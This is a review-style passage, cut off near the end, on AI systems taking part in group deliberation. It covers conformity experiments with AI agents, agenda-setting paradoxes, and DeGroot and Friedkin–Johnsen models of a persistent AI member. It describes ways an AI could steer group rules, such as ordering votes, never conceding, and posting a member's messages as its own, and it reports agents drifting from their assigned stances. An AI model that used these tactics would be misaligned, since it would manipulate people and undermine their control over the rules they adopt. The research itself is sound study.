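# AI participants in group deliberation and their influence on the rules and decisions groups choose

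## In what ways can an AI take part in a group decision?

Group deliberation is the exchange of information and arguments among people who have to reach one decision. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now follow a conversation among several people and reply within seconds, and researchers have begun to include them in these discussions. Some of these systems argue and vote, while others run the meeting, write the joint statement, coach one member in private or stand in for someone absent. The AI influences the result differently in each role, and its influence matters most when the group is choosing rules that it will have to follow.

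Suppose a five-person committee runs the common fund of a housing cooperative. Every year the members haggle over which projects get money, and this year they want to adopt a standing rule instead. They are considering three rules: equal shares for every project, shares in proportion to the number of residents a project serves, and shares according to need. They will talk for an hour and then vote.

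### The roles

An AI could join a group of five people as a sixth member. It would say which rule it favours, offer facts and reasons, answer objections and sometimes vote. Besides adding information and arguments, it would give each person one more member who agrees or disagrees with them. Its vote would turn a 3–2 result into 4–2 or a 3–3 tie, so the AI alone could block any rule that has a majority of one.

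Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Competent but Rigid*, built an AI that joined two English teachers as a voting member of a committee ranking three student essays. A scoring model supplied the AI's ranking and reasons, while a hidden human operator chose when it spoke, because speech software of the time could not keep up with live talk. All three members ranked the essays silently, presented their rankings, discussed them for up to fifteen minutes and voted, with the majority deciding each place. Of the twenty teachers who took part, eight supported the AI's equal vote outright and five strongly opposed it. Some objections to an AI member concern responsibility rather than competence. In *Exploring AI-Supported Disciplinary Mediation in Student Project Teams' Text-Based Communication* (2026), one participant argued that a team member, unlike a consultant, has to answer for the team's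 decision, so an AI, which cannot take responsibility for what it says, should not count as a member.

An AI facilitator declares no view on the outcome, but it summarises, asks questions and prompts quiet members, and so affects which facts and arguments get time. The committee may also let it set the agenda, which means deciding which options reach a vote, in what words and in what order. Agenda setting can determine the outcome without changing anyone's mind. For example, a committee of five might have two members who rank equal shares first, headcount second and need last, two who rank headcount first, need second and equal shares last, and one who prefers need, then equal shares, then headcount. In votes between two rules, equal shares beat headcount 3–2, headcount beats need 4–1, and need beats equal shares 3–2, so no rule beats both of the others. If the committee votes first on equal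 shares against headcount and then puts the winner against need, need wins. If it starts with headcount against need, equal shares win, and if it starts with equal shares against need, headcount wins.

An AI mediator collects the members' opinions and writes a joint statement for them to accept, criticise or reject. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested on groups in the United Kingdom. The mediator influences the group through its choice of wording. For example, all five members of a group may accept "Shares should reflect need" even though it leaves open who measures need, which is most of what they disagreed about. Much of this influence depends on whether a person reviews the drafts first. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes a human facilitator who edits the AI's drafts before members see them, and an AI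 that mediates alone where no human mediator is available.

An AI can act as a private adviser, talking to one member outside the meeting. It can shape what that person knows and which arguments they bring, without the other members seeing the conversation. Its designers can try to keep it from taking sides. The instructions in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), for instance, forbid the AI to argue for or against the policy under discussion, to praise or criticise the user's stance, or to try to make the user less extreme. Such rules restrain open advocacy but do not guarantee that the AI's choice of questions is neutral.

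Finally, a member who cannot attend could send an AI delegate to speak, bargain or vote on their behalf. The main argument for delegates is that they save people time and effort. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and return as the discussion moves on. A delegate takes over that work as well. It can influence every part of the decision that the absent member could have influenced, which raises the separate question of whether it represents that person faithfully.

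AI can also take other roles. *Agora* (2026) cites a survey by McKinney that lists eleven uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, bodies of ordinary citizens who deliberate on public questions, from helping with the agenda to writing consensus statements. A single system can also combine roles. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, sort AI systems by the part of the discussion they enter: moderation enforces boundaries, facilitation keeps the discussion moving, mediation reframes what people say to reduce friction, and debating adds opinions or awkward questions. Their own system joined 24 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and posted counterarguments to the majority view. One version acted partly as a debater and partly as a delegate: it also took private messages from the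 junior, reworded them and posted them as its own, so that the seniors could not tell the junior's dissent from the machine's. The juniors took part more, but they felt less safe and less satisfied than without the private channel. Because a role's name is a poor guide to its effects, it helps to ask which parts of the decision a system can affect.

### What counts as influence on the outcome

An AI's influence on the outcome is the difference between what groups decide with it and what comparable groups decide without it or with a different AI. If 60 of 100 committees with an AI member adopt the need rule, and 45 of 100 similar committees without one do, the influence on that choice is 15 percentage points. When the decision is an amount of money, the influence is the difference between the average amounts. Influence that pushes decisions in a particular direction is called steering, whether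 or not anyone intended it.

A single committee can't show whether an AI changed its decision, because it can't meet afresh without the AI. In the essay committees, the AI may have had less influence than the final rankings suggest. Nine of the ten groups ended on the ranking the AI had proposed at the start, and seven of the eleven teachers who had disagreed with that ranking came to accept it. But in eight of the ten groups, at least one teacher had independently chosen the same ranking, so with the AI's vote it already had a majority before the discussion began. The AI started alone and prevailed in only one group. Zheng and colleagues ran no committees without the AI, so it is unknown how often teachers would have reached the same rankings by themselves.

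The measured effect of an AI participant also depends on what the group is compared with. Adding an AI to a committee of five changes the committee's size as well as its make-up, and a sixth person might have shifted the decision just as far. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, dealt with this by keeping every team at three members. Some teams had three people, and in others one or two AIs took human places without the people being told. This design measures the effect of replacing a person with an AI, whereas comparing groups with and without an AI facilitator measures the effect of adding one.

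Persuading members is different from changing the group's decision. An AI may win over the one dissenter on a committee, turning a 4–1 vote into 5–0 without changing the outcome. It can also change the outcome through the order of votes without changing any member's opinion. Experiments that record only individual opinions before and after a discussion, as Yan and colleagues' did, therefore measure what goes into a group decision but not the decision itself.

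An AI's influence on a decision should also be measured separately from accuracy and agreement. An AI that corrects a false figure in the cooperative's accounts may improve the decision, but it has still influenced it. Accuracy also can't be measured for a sharing rule, which has no correct answer. As for agreement, *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) found that AI facilitators shifted some of the sums that groups gave to charities without significantly raising agreement.

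### How members of a group move one another

Any influence an AI has on a group acts on people who are already influencing each other. Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955) drew the standard distinction between informational influence, which is accepting what another person says as evidence about reality, and normative influence, which is conforming to what others expect. A committee member might change sides after hearing that the headcount rule bankrupted a neighbouring cooperative, which is informational influence, or to avoid being the only holdout, which is normative influence.

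Deutsch and Gerard used a task devised by Solomon Asch, in which people match the length of a line after hearing others unanimously give a wrong answer. On 24 such trials, students in separate booths followed the others into error 5.92 times on average. When the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the most accurate groups, the average rose to 12.47. Every such error hurt the group's chances, yet seven of the fifteen students in that condition spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the other members. Students who sat face to face, with no prize, made 7.08 errors, and those who first wrote their own judgment on paper made fewer than three. Each condition had only about a dozen people, but the basic effect has lasted. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment with 210 people in Bern and found errors on 33% of the critical trials, or 25%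 when correct answers earned money. On political questions, which are nearer to a choice of rules, 38% of answers conformed. In all these experiments, the pressure came from humans.

One way to tell the two influences apart is to compare what people say in front of the group with what they say in private. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* distinguishes compliance, where someone goes along publicly but keeps their own belief, from acceptance, where the belief itself changes. In the cooperative, a secret ballot would show the difference, because members would feel much less pressure to comply.

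Both majorities and minorities can influence the other members of a group. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Minority Influence and Conversion Behavior in a Perceptual Task*, argued that the two kinds of influence work differently. People facing a majority compare their answer with the group's and ask why they differ, whereas people facing a minority that sticks to its view eventually look again at the matter itself, and may change their minds privately while refusing to agree in public. In their experiment, a confederate called blue slides green. Hardly anyone agreed with her aloud, but when students believed that hers was a minority view, the afterimages they reported shifted towards those that a green slide would leave. Moscovici and Personnaz called the effect more suggestive than firmly established, and Prislin (2022), in *Minority Influence*, notes that later findings cast doubt on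 a special process for minorities. On Prislin's reading of the literature, minorities rarely prevail, and when they do it is mostly by making the majority question its position.

A single AI member is outnumbered by the humans in its group, but it can create a majority by agreeing with one of them. In the essay study, one teacher still disagreed after hearing her colleague, but began to doubt herself when she saw that the AI had given the same ranking as the colleague.

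Groups also have trouble using what their members know. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel of specialists that dwells on an applicant's track record, which everyone can judge, and neglects what only one of them understands. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks. In the version described in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* (Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert, 2018), three judges compare candidate A, who has six good points and three bad ones, with candidate B, who has three good points and six bad ones. All the judges know A's bad points and B's good ones, but each knows only two of A's good points and two of B's bad ones, with no overlap between judges. Each judge therefore knows of three good points for B and only two for A, and they can discover that A is better only by pooling what they know. *Interpersonal heart rate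 synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found groups eight times less likely to reach the best decision in such tasks than when everyone had all the facts.

Groups discuss shared facts more than unshared ones partly because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up. Shared facts are also socially rewarding to mention. Once mentioned, they get repeated, and repetition can itself affect judgment. Fiedler and colleagues played recorded descriptions of four applicants for a shared flat to people who sat alone, and repeated the good points of a weak applicant. Listeners rated this applicant 56 out of 100, against 46 in a separate group that heard no repetitions. Listeners who had been warned to disregard repetition gave a rating of 60. An AI facilitator that keeps summarising the discussion may well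 strengthen this bias, while an AI that has read every member's papers could bring an unshared fact into the open. Both possibilities are conjecture, because the flat-share experiments involved no AI.

### Why a rule is different

A rule choice fixes how later decisions are made or what members may do. Examples include sanctions, quotas, voting rules and the cooperative's sharing rule. If the committee had only divided this year's 100,000 euros, an AI that persuaded it to shift five percentage points to one project would have moved 5,000 euros, and the members could have reversed the shift next year. The same shift written into a rule moves 50,000 euros over ten years, without the AI having to persuade anyone again.

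The rule is also harder to reverse. If amending it requires a two-thirds majority, three members can adopt it but four must agree to undo it. Some projects come to depend on the money, which gives their supporters a new reason to defend the rule. A small or accidental influence on the committee's choice can therefore last long after the discussion ends.

Few experiments put an AI into a human group that makes rules of this kind, and most of the evidence comes from less similar tasks. Judging the lengths of lines is the least similar, because there is a right answer and it has no consequences for the group. Ranking essays or survival equipment involves real argument, but nobody has to live with the result. Dividing a charity budget, as Parisi and colleagues' groups did, is closer because members weigh competing values with real money, though each division is a separate decision.

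Conventions, like rules, coordinate later behaviour. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports experiments with 127 people on how people and AI agents arrive at shared descriptions of abstract figures. The share of AI agents in a group ranged from zero to three quarters, and only six people took part in the condition with the highest share. Such conventions differ from rules in that they grow out of repeated use, without anyone proposing, voting on or enforcing them.

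*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) studies the choice of rules itself, but all of its participants are AI agents. They choose between a group whose members can punish and reward one another and a group whose members cannot. Each agent chooses only for itself and can choose again in the next round, whereas the cooperative's two outvoted members would have to follow the rule that the other three adopted.

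## Do people give way when AI members outnumber them or disagree with them?

A committee member whom everyone else opposes can hold out, go along in public without being persuaded, or change their mind. In Asch's conformity experiments the opposing majority was human. People have fewer reasons to seek the approval of AI agents, which can't bear a grudge or return a favour. Several agents that run on one language model may also make the same mistake, so their agreement is weak evidence. Even so, experiments find that people sometimes shift towards the views of a group of agents, mostly on questions of fact, and that some feel pressure to agree.

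In a 2000 experiment by Foster and Coovert, cited by Zheng and colleagues, a simulated agent's recommendations influenced student groups' decisions whether or not the recommendations were true. In Zheng and colleagues' own essay committees, teachers could easily consult the AI member but had trouble arguing with it. It supported its scores with sentences quoted from the essays. It changed its ranking of two essays only if its scores for them were uncertain, the teachers disagreed with the ranking, and all of them then accepted the swap. The teachers thought the AI made the decision fairer and more objective, but it kept a secondary role because it couldn't build on what they said. Current language models can, so that finding describes the technology of 2023 more than AI members in general.

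### Three agents against one person

In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people in Britain and the United States each joined a group chat whose other three members were GPT-4o agents. Each person discussed a factual claim, such as "Koalas belong to the bear family", and a value question, such as whether restaurant customers must always leave a tip. They marked their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 at the start and after each of four rounds of messages.

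In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant and two took their side. The spreading condition began the same way, but one ally changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

The first two columns below show averages over the four rounds, as implied by the coefficients of Lee and Lee's regression. Distance counts movement in either direction, while opposite shifts cancel out in net movement.

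| Question and condition | Distance moved (points) | Net movement (points) | Switched sides at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, majority | 31 | 12 away from own starting view | 46% |
| Factual, minority | 24 | 13 away | 26% |
| Factual, spreading | 18 | 3 away | 37% |
| Value, majority | 11 | 4 away | 12% |
| Value, minority | 11 | 2 further into own view | 9% |
| Value, spreading | 11 | 5 further into own view | 9% |

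The firmest result is that, on factual claims, people's views moved furthest when all three agents opposed them. They moved further than people in the spreading condition after every round, and further than people in the minority condition after the last two. But some moved towards the agents' view while others became more committed to their own. Averaged over the four rounds, people who faced three opponents showed no more net movement away from their starting view than people who faced one. The differences in how many switched sides could also be due to chance, since each condition had only 41 to 43 people. On value questions, which are closer to a choice of rules, the number of opponents made almost no difference.

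We can check how noisy these averages are because the minority and spreading conditions were identical for the first two rounds, with one opponent and two allies. After the second round, people in the minority condition had still moved 13 points away from their starting view on factual claims, while people in the spreading condition had hardly moved on balance. Only chance can explain that gap, and it is larger than any difference between conditions in the net-movement column. The experiment therefore can't establish whether watching opposition spread is persuasive in itself, although some participants said it was. One said, "When others started joining the minority, I felt I must have missed something."

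Two features of Lee and Lee's design make the movement harder to interpret. There was no condition without agents, so some people may have moved simply because they thought about the question five times. The agents' side also depended on the participant's first answer, so they argued for the truth when the participant was wrong and for a falsehood when the participant was right. The averages therefore combine people who corrected an error with people who were talked out of a correct answer.

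### Going along or changing one's mind

Lee and Lee also asked whether people who changed their stated position were only complying or had changed their belief, which they call conversion. Moscovici's theory predicts that a majority will mostly produce compliance, while a persistent minority will mostly produce conversion.

The evidence for this pattern among AI agents is thin. Participants rated how far they had answered against their true belief and how far their belief had changed, and neither rating differed reliably between conditions. The way people's positions shifted during the session gives a weak hint. In a companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that on factual claims, 14 of the 43 people who faced one opponent moved steadily towards the opposing side, as did 10 of the 41 who faced three. Most of the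 others in both conditions went back and forth. Lee and Lee interpret the steady movement as something like conversion, but the difference is only a handful of people, and the session lasted about eleven minutes. A better test would ask the same people again in private some days later, with no agents present to comply with.

Allies made a larger difference than opponents on value questions. Of the 43 people who had two agents on their side, 18 grew steadily more committed to their starting view, compared with 7 of the 41 who had none. An AI member that agrees with someone may therefore harden that person's position, which can block a compromise as effectively as opposition.

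Participants also rated the agents as more trustworthy and competent in the minority condition than in the majority condition. Lee and Lee interpret this as credit for the dissenter, but the ratings averaged all three agents, two of which had agreed with the participant. The dissenter's own ratings were slightly lower than the other two agents', though not reliably so. Some participants did dismiss the agreeing agents as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. Others thought three agents that agreed with one another seemed scripted, and resisted them for that reason.

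### One voice or several

Three agents usually make more arguments than one agent, so a larger group might persuade people just by offering more arguments. Song, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, removed this difference by writing a fixed set of arguments for each side of a topic, which either one agent delivered alone or three or five agents delivered in turns. The 94 participants, who knew they were talking to AI, discussed whether self-driving cars should be allowed on roads and whether violent video games promote violence in young people. The agents agreed with each person on one topic and disagreed on the other.

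When the agents disagreed with people, those who heard three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while those who heard one moved 0.16 points away. The gap is substantial, at about 0.7 standard deviations, but each condition had only about thirty people. Five agents were not reliably more persuasive than one. Song and colleagues suggest that unanimous opposition from five agents felt like a threat to people's freedom to decide, so they resisted. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and did not test it.

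The effect also depended on the topic. Three agents shifted people's views on video games more than one agent did, but the number of agents made no difference on self-driving cars. Whether games cause violence is largely a factual question, while whether to allow self-driving cars is a choice about what the rules should be. This fits the contrast between facts and values in Lee and Lee's results, although two topics are too few to confirm it.

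People felt more pressure to agree when they faced more agents. On a seven-point scale, those facing five agents rated this pressure at an average of 3.8 on self-driving cars and 3.7 on video games, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 for those facing one. They did not report relying more on the agents' information. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the extra agents added normative influence but not informational influence. Despite this pressure, people did not give way on self-driving cars.

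Some of the pressure may have come from how the discussion was run. A host agent led the conversation, and participants recalled it naming the other agents and announcing that they all agreed. One participant said this "made me feel like an outsider". Age also complicates the comparison, because people in the five-agent condition were nearly seven years younger on average than those in the other two, and within that condition younger people tended to report more pressure.

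When the agents agreed with the participant, five agents moved opinions 0.58 points further from the middle of the scale, compared with 0.13 for three agents and 0.25 for one. Only the difference between five and three agents was reliable. These results give some support to the idea that agents who agree with people make their opinions more extreme, but not to the idea that the effect grows steadily with the number of agents.

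### When the agents have votes

Participants in these two experiments could ignore the agents because no joint decision followed. Hu and colleagues instead had each participant design a bridge truss with two AI teammates. All three had an equal vote on the design, so two agents that agreed could overrule the person without persuading them.

People who were outvoted did not react with strong negative emotions as long as the result turned out well. But their self-confidence did not consistently reflect whether the team's choice had been better or worse than their own, so they may have learned the wrong lesson about when to trust their judgment. A single AI that was often wrong significantly lowered the team's performance. Majority voting offers little protection in a team of three, because an unreliable member casts the deciding vote whenever the other two disagree.

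The calm that Hu and colleagues observed depended on a good outcome. An outvoted bridge designer can learn whether the vote was a good one because the quality of a design can be measured. Members of the housing cooperative have no such measure for their sharing rule, so they could disagree about whether the outcome was good, and someone who was outvoted may go on losing money under the rule for years.

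### Why one person among agents is a poor model of a committee

Lee and Lee, Song and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues each placed one person among AI agents, a setup that resembles an online discussion in which automated accounts outnumber people. The housing committee instead has five people and perhaps one AI, which changes several things.

In a group with several human members, someone who doubts the AI can look for a human ally, and someone who finds it convincing can repeat its argument to people who would have ignored it coming from the AI. Experiments with only one human participant can't detect either effect. In Lee and Lee's minority condition, one agent dissented, as a lone AI member might, but the participant's two allies were also AI agents. The participant also couldn't sway the agents, which kept or changed sides on a schedule.

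Whether a change of opinion alters the decision also depends on the initial split of votes. Suppose the committee is choosing between equal shares and the need rule, and an AI without a vote argues for need, with a one-in-ten chance of persuading each supporter of equal shares. If equal shares lead 3–2, one convert is enough, and the chance of at least one is 27%. If equal shares lead 5–0, three members have to switch, and the chance is below 1%, even though the AI is equally persuasive. The calculation assumes members decide independently. In a real discussion, the first convert might persuade others, or the others might talk that person out of it.

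Few experiments vary the share of AI agents in groups with several people. The game in which people and agents settled on descriptions of abstract figures varied that share, but its groups never voted.

### One AI among several people

Yan and colleagues studied groups closer to an ordinary committee, since many of their three-member teams had two people and one AI. The 905 participants spent ten minutes in a text chat ranking survival equipment, inventing a film plot or discussing whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or a group of pedestrians. The researchers instructed the AI to be either supportive (encouraging people and seeking agreement) or contrarian (questioning assumptions and raising objections).

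In these teams, a contrarian AI lowered psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up or make a mistake without being punished, by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human teams. It also lowered discussion quality, scored by raters who did not know which teams included an AI, by 0.86 standard deviations. A supportive AI raised discussion quality by 0.59 standard deviations and left psychological safety unchanged. The AI's choice of words explained little of the loss of safety. Yan and colleagues suggest that disrupted turn-taking or violated expectations may have caused it, but members may simply have disliked being contradicted. Participants identified AI teammates as AI only 31% of the time and mistook humans for AI almost as often, so most of them were reacting to what they took to be a difficult person. They might react differently to a declared AI.

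Despite their discomfort, members of teams with a contrarian AI improved their individual rankings on the survival task by 0.85 standard deviations more than members of all-human teams did. They evidently changed some answers, but they might have adopted the AI's suggestions or found better answers while replying to its objections. The car dilemma is the closest of the three tasks to a choice of rules, but the raters scored how well people reasoned about it, so their scores can't show whether the AI moved anyone towards saving the passenger or the pedestrians.

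An AI can also argue on behalf of an outnumbered member. *Voice for the Voiceless* reports in detail on the groups of three seniors and one junior in which an AI challenged the majority. The groups decided whom to promote and which company to hire. Juniors were told that the seniors could raise their pay, which gave the juniors a reason not to annoy them. Each group held one discussion without the AI and one with it. In some groups the AI wrote only its own counterarguments, about one for every eight messages, while in others the junior could also speak through it in secret. The juniors' average ratings on seven-point scales were as follows.

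| Junior's rating | No AI | AI with its own counterarguments | AI also voicing the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Influence on the decision | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

The private channel was meant to protect juniors by letting them speak through the AI, and some found this easier. But the seniors gave the AI's opinions little weight. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one senior, unaware that some of those opinions came from a colleague. One junior put the AI's impact at "about 0.5 people". Juniors watched the group pass over their arguments and could not claim credit for them with the people who seemed to control their pay. They also had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its next turn.

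Juniors with the private channel typed somewhat more, averaging 709 characters compared with 578 without any AI, but the difference falls just short of statistical significance. The researchers treated messages sent through the AI as the junior's own contributions. Seniors typed more too, so the juniors' share of the conversation did not reliably change.

The simpler version, in which the AI made its own objections, worked better for juniors. It meant they weren't alone in disagreeing, and one said they no longer felt like the only person who stood out. Only 24 juniors took part, split between the two versions, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

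The groups chose the option designed to appeal to the seniors 79% of the time in the promotion decision and 83% of the time in the contract decision. Those percentages combine discussions with and without the AI, so we can't tell from them whether either version of the AI changed a decision. Juniors who were more satisfied when the AI argued alongside them did not necessarily win more often.

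## When does a persistent AI member determine what the group settles on?

Most people on a committee eventually concede something because they get tired or don't want to seem difficult. An AI member has neither reason to concede and can defend one position for as long as the discussion lasts. In the simplest mathematical model of group opinion, this persistence alone leads everyone to adopt the AI's view, even if nobody finds the AI especially convincing. In a slightly more realistic model, the other members move only part of the way towards the AI's view, and how far they move depends on how firmly they hold their first opinions.

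### The arithmetic of never giving way

Suppose three members of the housing cooperative and one AI are discussing what percentage of the common fund to distribute according to need. The three people start at 0 and the AI wants 100. In a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each member's view is replaced in every round with a weighted average of everyone's views, including their own. If all four views have equal weight and all four members update, everyone is at 25 after one round and stays there.

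Now suppose the AI never moves. Each person still gives it a quarter of the weight, so a group of people at view h moves to 0.75h + 25 in the next round. The distance between the people and the AI shrinks by a quarter each time, and after t rounds the people have reached

h(t) = 100(1 − 0.75^t).

Suppose the people start at 0, the AI stays at 100, and each person gives the AI's view 25% of the weight in every round. The people's view reaches 25 after the first round, 44 after the second, 58 after the third and 76 after the fifth. If the members had to vote for either 0 or 100 and chose whichever was closer to their view, the people's votes would switch from 0 to 100 in the third round. Giving the AI less weight only delays the result. At 5%, people would need 28 rounds to reach 76, but they would still approach 100. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*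 (2018) describes how dramatically DeGroot's model changes when some members never change their views.

This result depends on people's first opinions having no lasting influence on them. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, proposed a more general model in which the circumstances that shaped a person's first opinion continue to affect it throughout the discussion. DeGroot's model is the limiting case in which that effect disappears. If each of the three people keeps half the weight on their first view, they stop moving when h = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.75h + 25), which gives h = 20, and the AI can't move them any further by repeating its position.

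In general, if people keep a weight k on their first view and give the AI a share w of the remaining weight, they settle at 100(1 − k)w / (k + (1 − k)w). The table shows the results when w is a quarter.

| Weight on first view | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DeGroot) | 25 | 76 | 100 |
| One tenth | 23 | 60 | 69 |
| One fifth | 20 | 46 | 50 |
| One half | 13 | 20 | 20 |

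Even a weak attachment to one's first view therefore limits the AI's influence. Another persistent member has a similar effect. If one of the three people also refuses to move from 0, while the other two simply average what they hear, those two settle at 50.

Real people seem to be closer to the lower rows of the table. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) explains most failures to agree by people's attachment to their initial opinions rather than by a lack of contact. Lee and Lee's experiment, in which one person faced three agents that never changed sides, is a rough test of how far people move. With equal weights, DeGroot's model predicts that the person would close three quarters of the distance to the agents in the first round and more than 99% by the fourth. People's average net movement was far smaller, even on factual claims. The weight k may also differ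 between topics. Friedkin said in a UC Santa Barbara news article that people in group tests were more open to influence on some issues than on others.

### Repeated meetings

Holding on to an initial view protects people less from the AI's influence if that view changes from one meeting to the next. Most committees meet more than once, and members may start each meeting from the conclusion of the last one. If the three people in the example do this while giving half the weight to the view they brought to each meeting, they finish the first five meetings at 20, 36, 49, 59 and 67. Their views eventually converge on the AI's position, although it never moves anyone by more than 20 points in a single meeting.

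Researchers have used models of this kind to study the climate negotiations that led to the Paris Agreement. Wang, Swartling Sennhed and colleagues (2026), in *Intransigence or compromise*, added a vote after each discussion. The vote's result is the median view. Anyone too far from it refuses to move in the next discussion, while everyone else compromises. In their example, one member of a group of five starts at 1 and the other four at 0. All five have equal influence, and those willing to compromise keep a tenth of the weight on the view they brought to the discussion.

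Without the votes, the group settles at 0.2, the average of the starting views. With them, it settles at about 0.71. The dissenter has to hold out for only one discussion, in which the other four move from 0 to 0.64. The median is then close enough for the dissenter to start compromising too, but the others have already moved most of the way toward the dissenter's view. They move this far because they keep compromising after winning the vote. An AI or a human who holds firm whenever outvoted could gain in the same way.

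This is a calculation, and real majorities may be less accommodating. Wang and colleagues prove that their groups always reach agreement if members accept results that differ from their own opinions by up to half the initial spread of opinions. People who expect to lose money under a rule may accept only a much smaller difference.

### Do AI members actually hold their position?

The arithmetic assumes that the AI stays at 100. A developer can instruct a language model to hold a position, but models don't always do so. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) simulated discussions of climate change, vaccines and gun control among 30 copies of a language model. They assigned each copy a stance, from complete disagreement to complete agreement, and kept reminding it of that stance. They then tested which equations best predicted how the copies'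 opinions changed.

The assigned stance had little effect, with a weight of at most 0.04 in the fitted equations, compared with 0.17 to 0.37 for a pull towards one view shared by all the agents. Including this pull in the equations reduced the error in predicting the group's average opinion by up to 88%. The shared view differed between the three model families and between topics, which suggests that it comes largely from training, although the prompts and the method of scoring opinions may contribute. An AI told to defend equal shares might therefore drift during a long discussion towards the rule its underlying model tends to support, and then be hard to sway.

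An AI's opening view may also be a poor guide to where it will pull the group. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three agents exchanged opinions about which disease fitted a set of symptoms. In some runs, agents came to give the correct disease a higher probability than any of them had given it at the start. Neither DeGroot's model nor Friedkin and Johnsen's can produce this, because both average the agents' views, and an average can't be higher than the highest view that goes into it.

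Pokharel and Dantu explain it with a model in which each agent has a hidden belief that keeps pulling on its stated opinion. For Llama-3.1-70B, their model explained 44% of the variation in new runs, compared with about 5% for the two older models. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than the older models, and for gpt-oss-20b it did far worse. The hidden pull therefore depends on the language model, and a group can't assume that its AI member has one or lacks one.

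In groups made up only of AI agents, small distortions in how the agents put their beliefs into words can also compound until they agree confidently on a wrong answer. This happened in simulations in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) when agents merely averaged one another's views. Agents anchored to their prior views moved much less.

### People and agents agreeing on a description

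Unlike these simulations, the experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* included people. It varied the number of AI agents and how persistent they were. Each session had 24 players and lasted 40 rounds. Each round put the players in new random pairs and showed both members of a pair the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each player wrote one English sentence describing it, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. Players knew that a partner might be an AI but not how many agents were in the session.

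The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open-weight model well behind today's best. Their basic instructions were to earn as many points as possible, with no advice on whether to imitate or persist. Chen and colleagues measured agreement as the average similarity between the players' descriptions in the last round, where 1 means identical. The ratio in the last column compares the agents' contribution to ideas with their contribution to words.

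| Session | People / agents | Final agreement | Ideas-to-words ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 24 / 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% agents | 21 / 3 | 0.75 | below 1 |
| 33.3% agents | 16 / 8 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 50% agents | 12 / 12 | 0.59 | 1.24 |
| 75% agents | 6 / 18 | 0.73 | 1.27 |
| 33.3%, told to adopt | 16 / 8 | no reliable change from 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 33.3%, told to persist | 16 / 8 | 0.48 | 1.30 |
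| 33.3%, weaker model | 16 / 8 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Agreement rose slightly with three agents, fell sharply with eight or twelve, and recovered with eighteen. Chen and colleagues suggest that a few agents adapt to the people and help them converge, a moderate number compete with them, and a large number draw them towards the agents' own descriptions.

However, each row of the table is a single group. The statistical tests compare players, and players in one session influence one another for 40 rounds, so the tests can't measure how much two groups with the same mix would differ by chance. A second group of 24 people might have finished at 0.65 or 0.75. The fall from 0.70 to 0.53 is large enough to take seriously, but the rise from 0.70 to 0.75 could easily be due to chance, as could the difference between the sessions with eight and twelve agents.

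The recovery at 75% also has a partly mechanical explanation. With eighteen agents among 24 players, 153 of the 276 possible pairs consist of two agents, and only 15 consist of two people. Copies of one model describe the figure in similar ways from the first round, so their agreement with one another raises the group's average whatever the people do. Final agreement alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the people joined in. The direction of movement is better evidence. In every session where agents made up at least a third of the players, people moved towards the agents' initial descriptions more than agents moved towards the people's. With only three agents, the difference was reversed, but this could be due to chance.

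The descriptions also changed. With three agents, the group settled on sentences that compared the figure to something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while with eighteen the sentences listed triangles and squares. The average score fell from 0.80 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 (pure geometry) to 1 (a vivid comparison to a real thing).

### Contributing words and contributing ideas

A group may borrow an AI's vocabulary while keeping its own ideas, so Chen and colleagues measured the two separately. They took the words that appeared in each of the last five rounds and counted how often agents and people had used them in the three rounds after each word first appeared. They adjusted the counts for the number of agents and people, so a score of 0.5 means that an average agent and an average person used the words equally often. They did the same for ideas, using clusters of descriptions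 that mention similar objects, attributes and relations. They then divided the score for ideas by the score for words and called the result the conceptual-lexical ratio.

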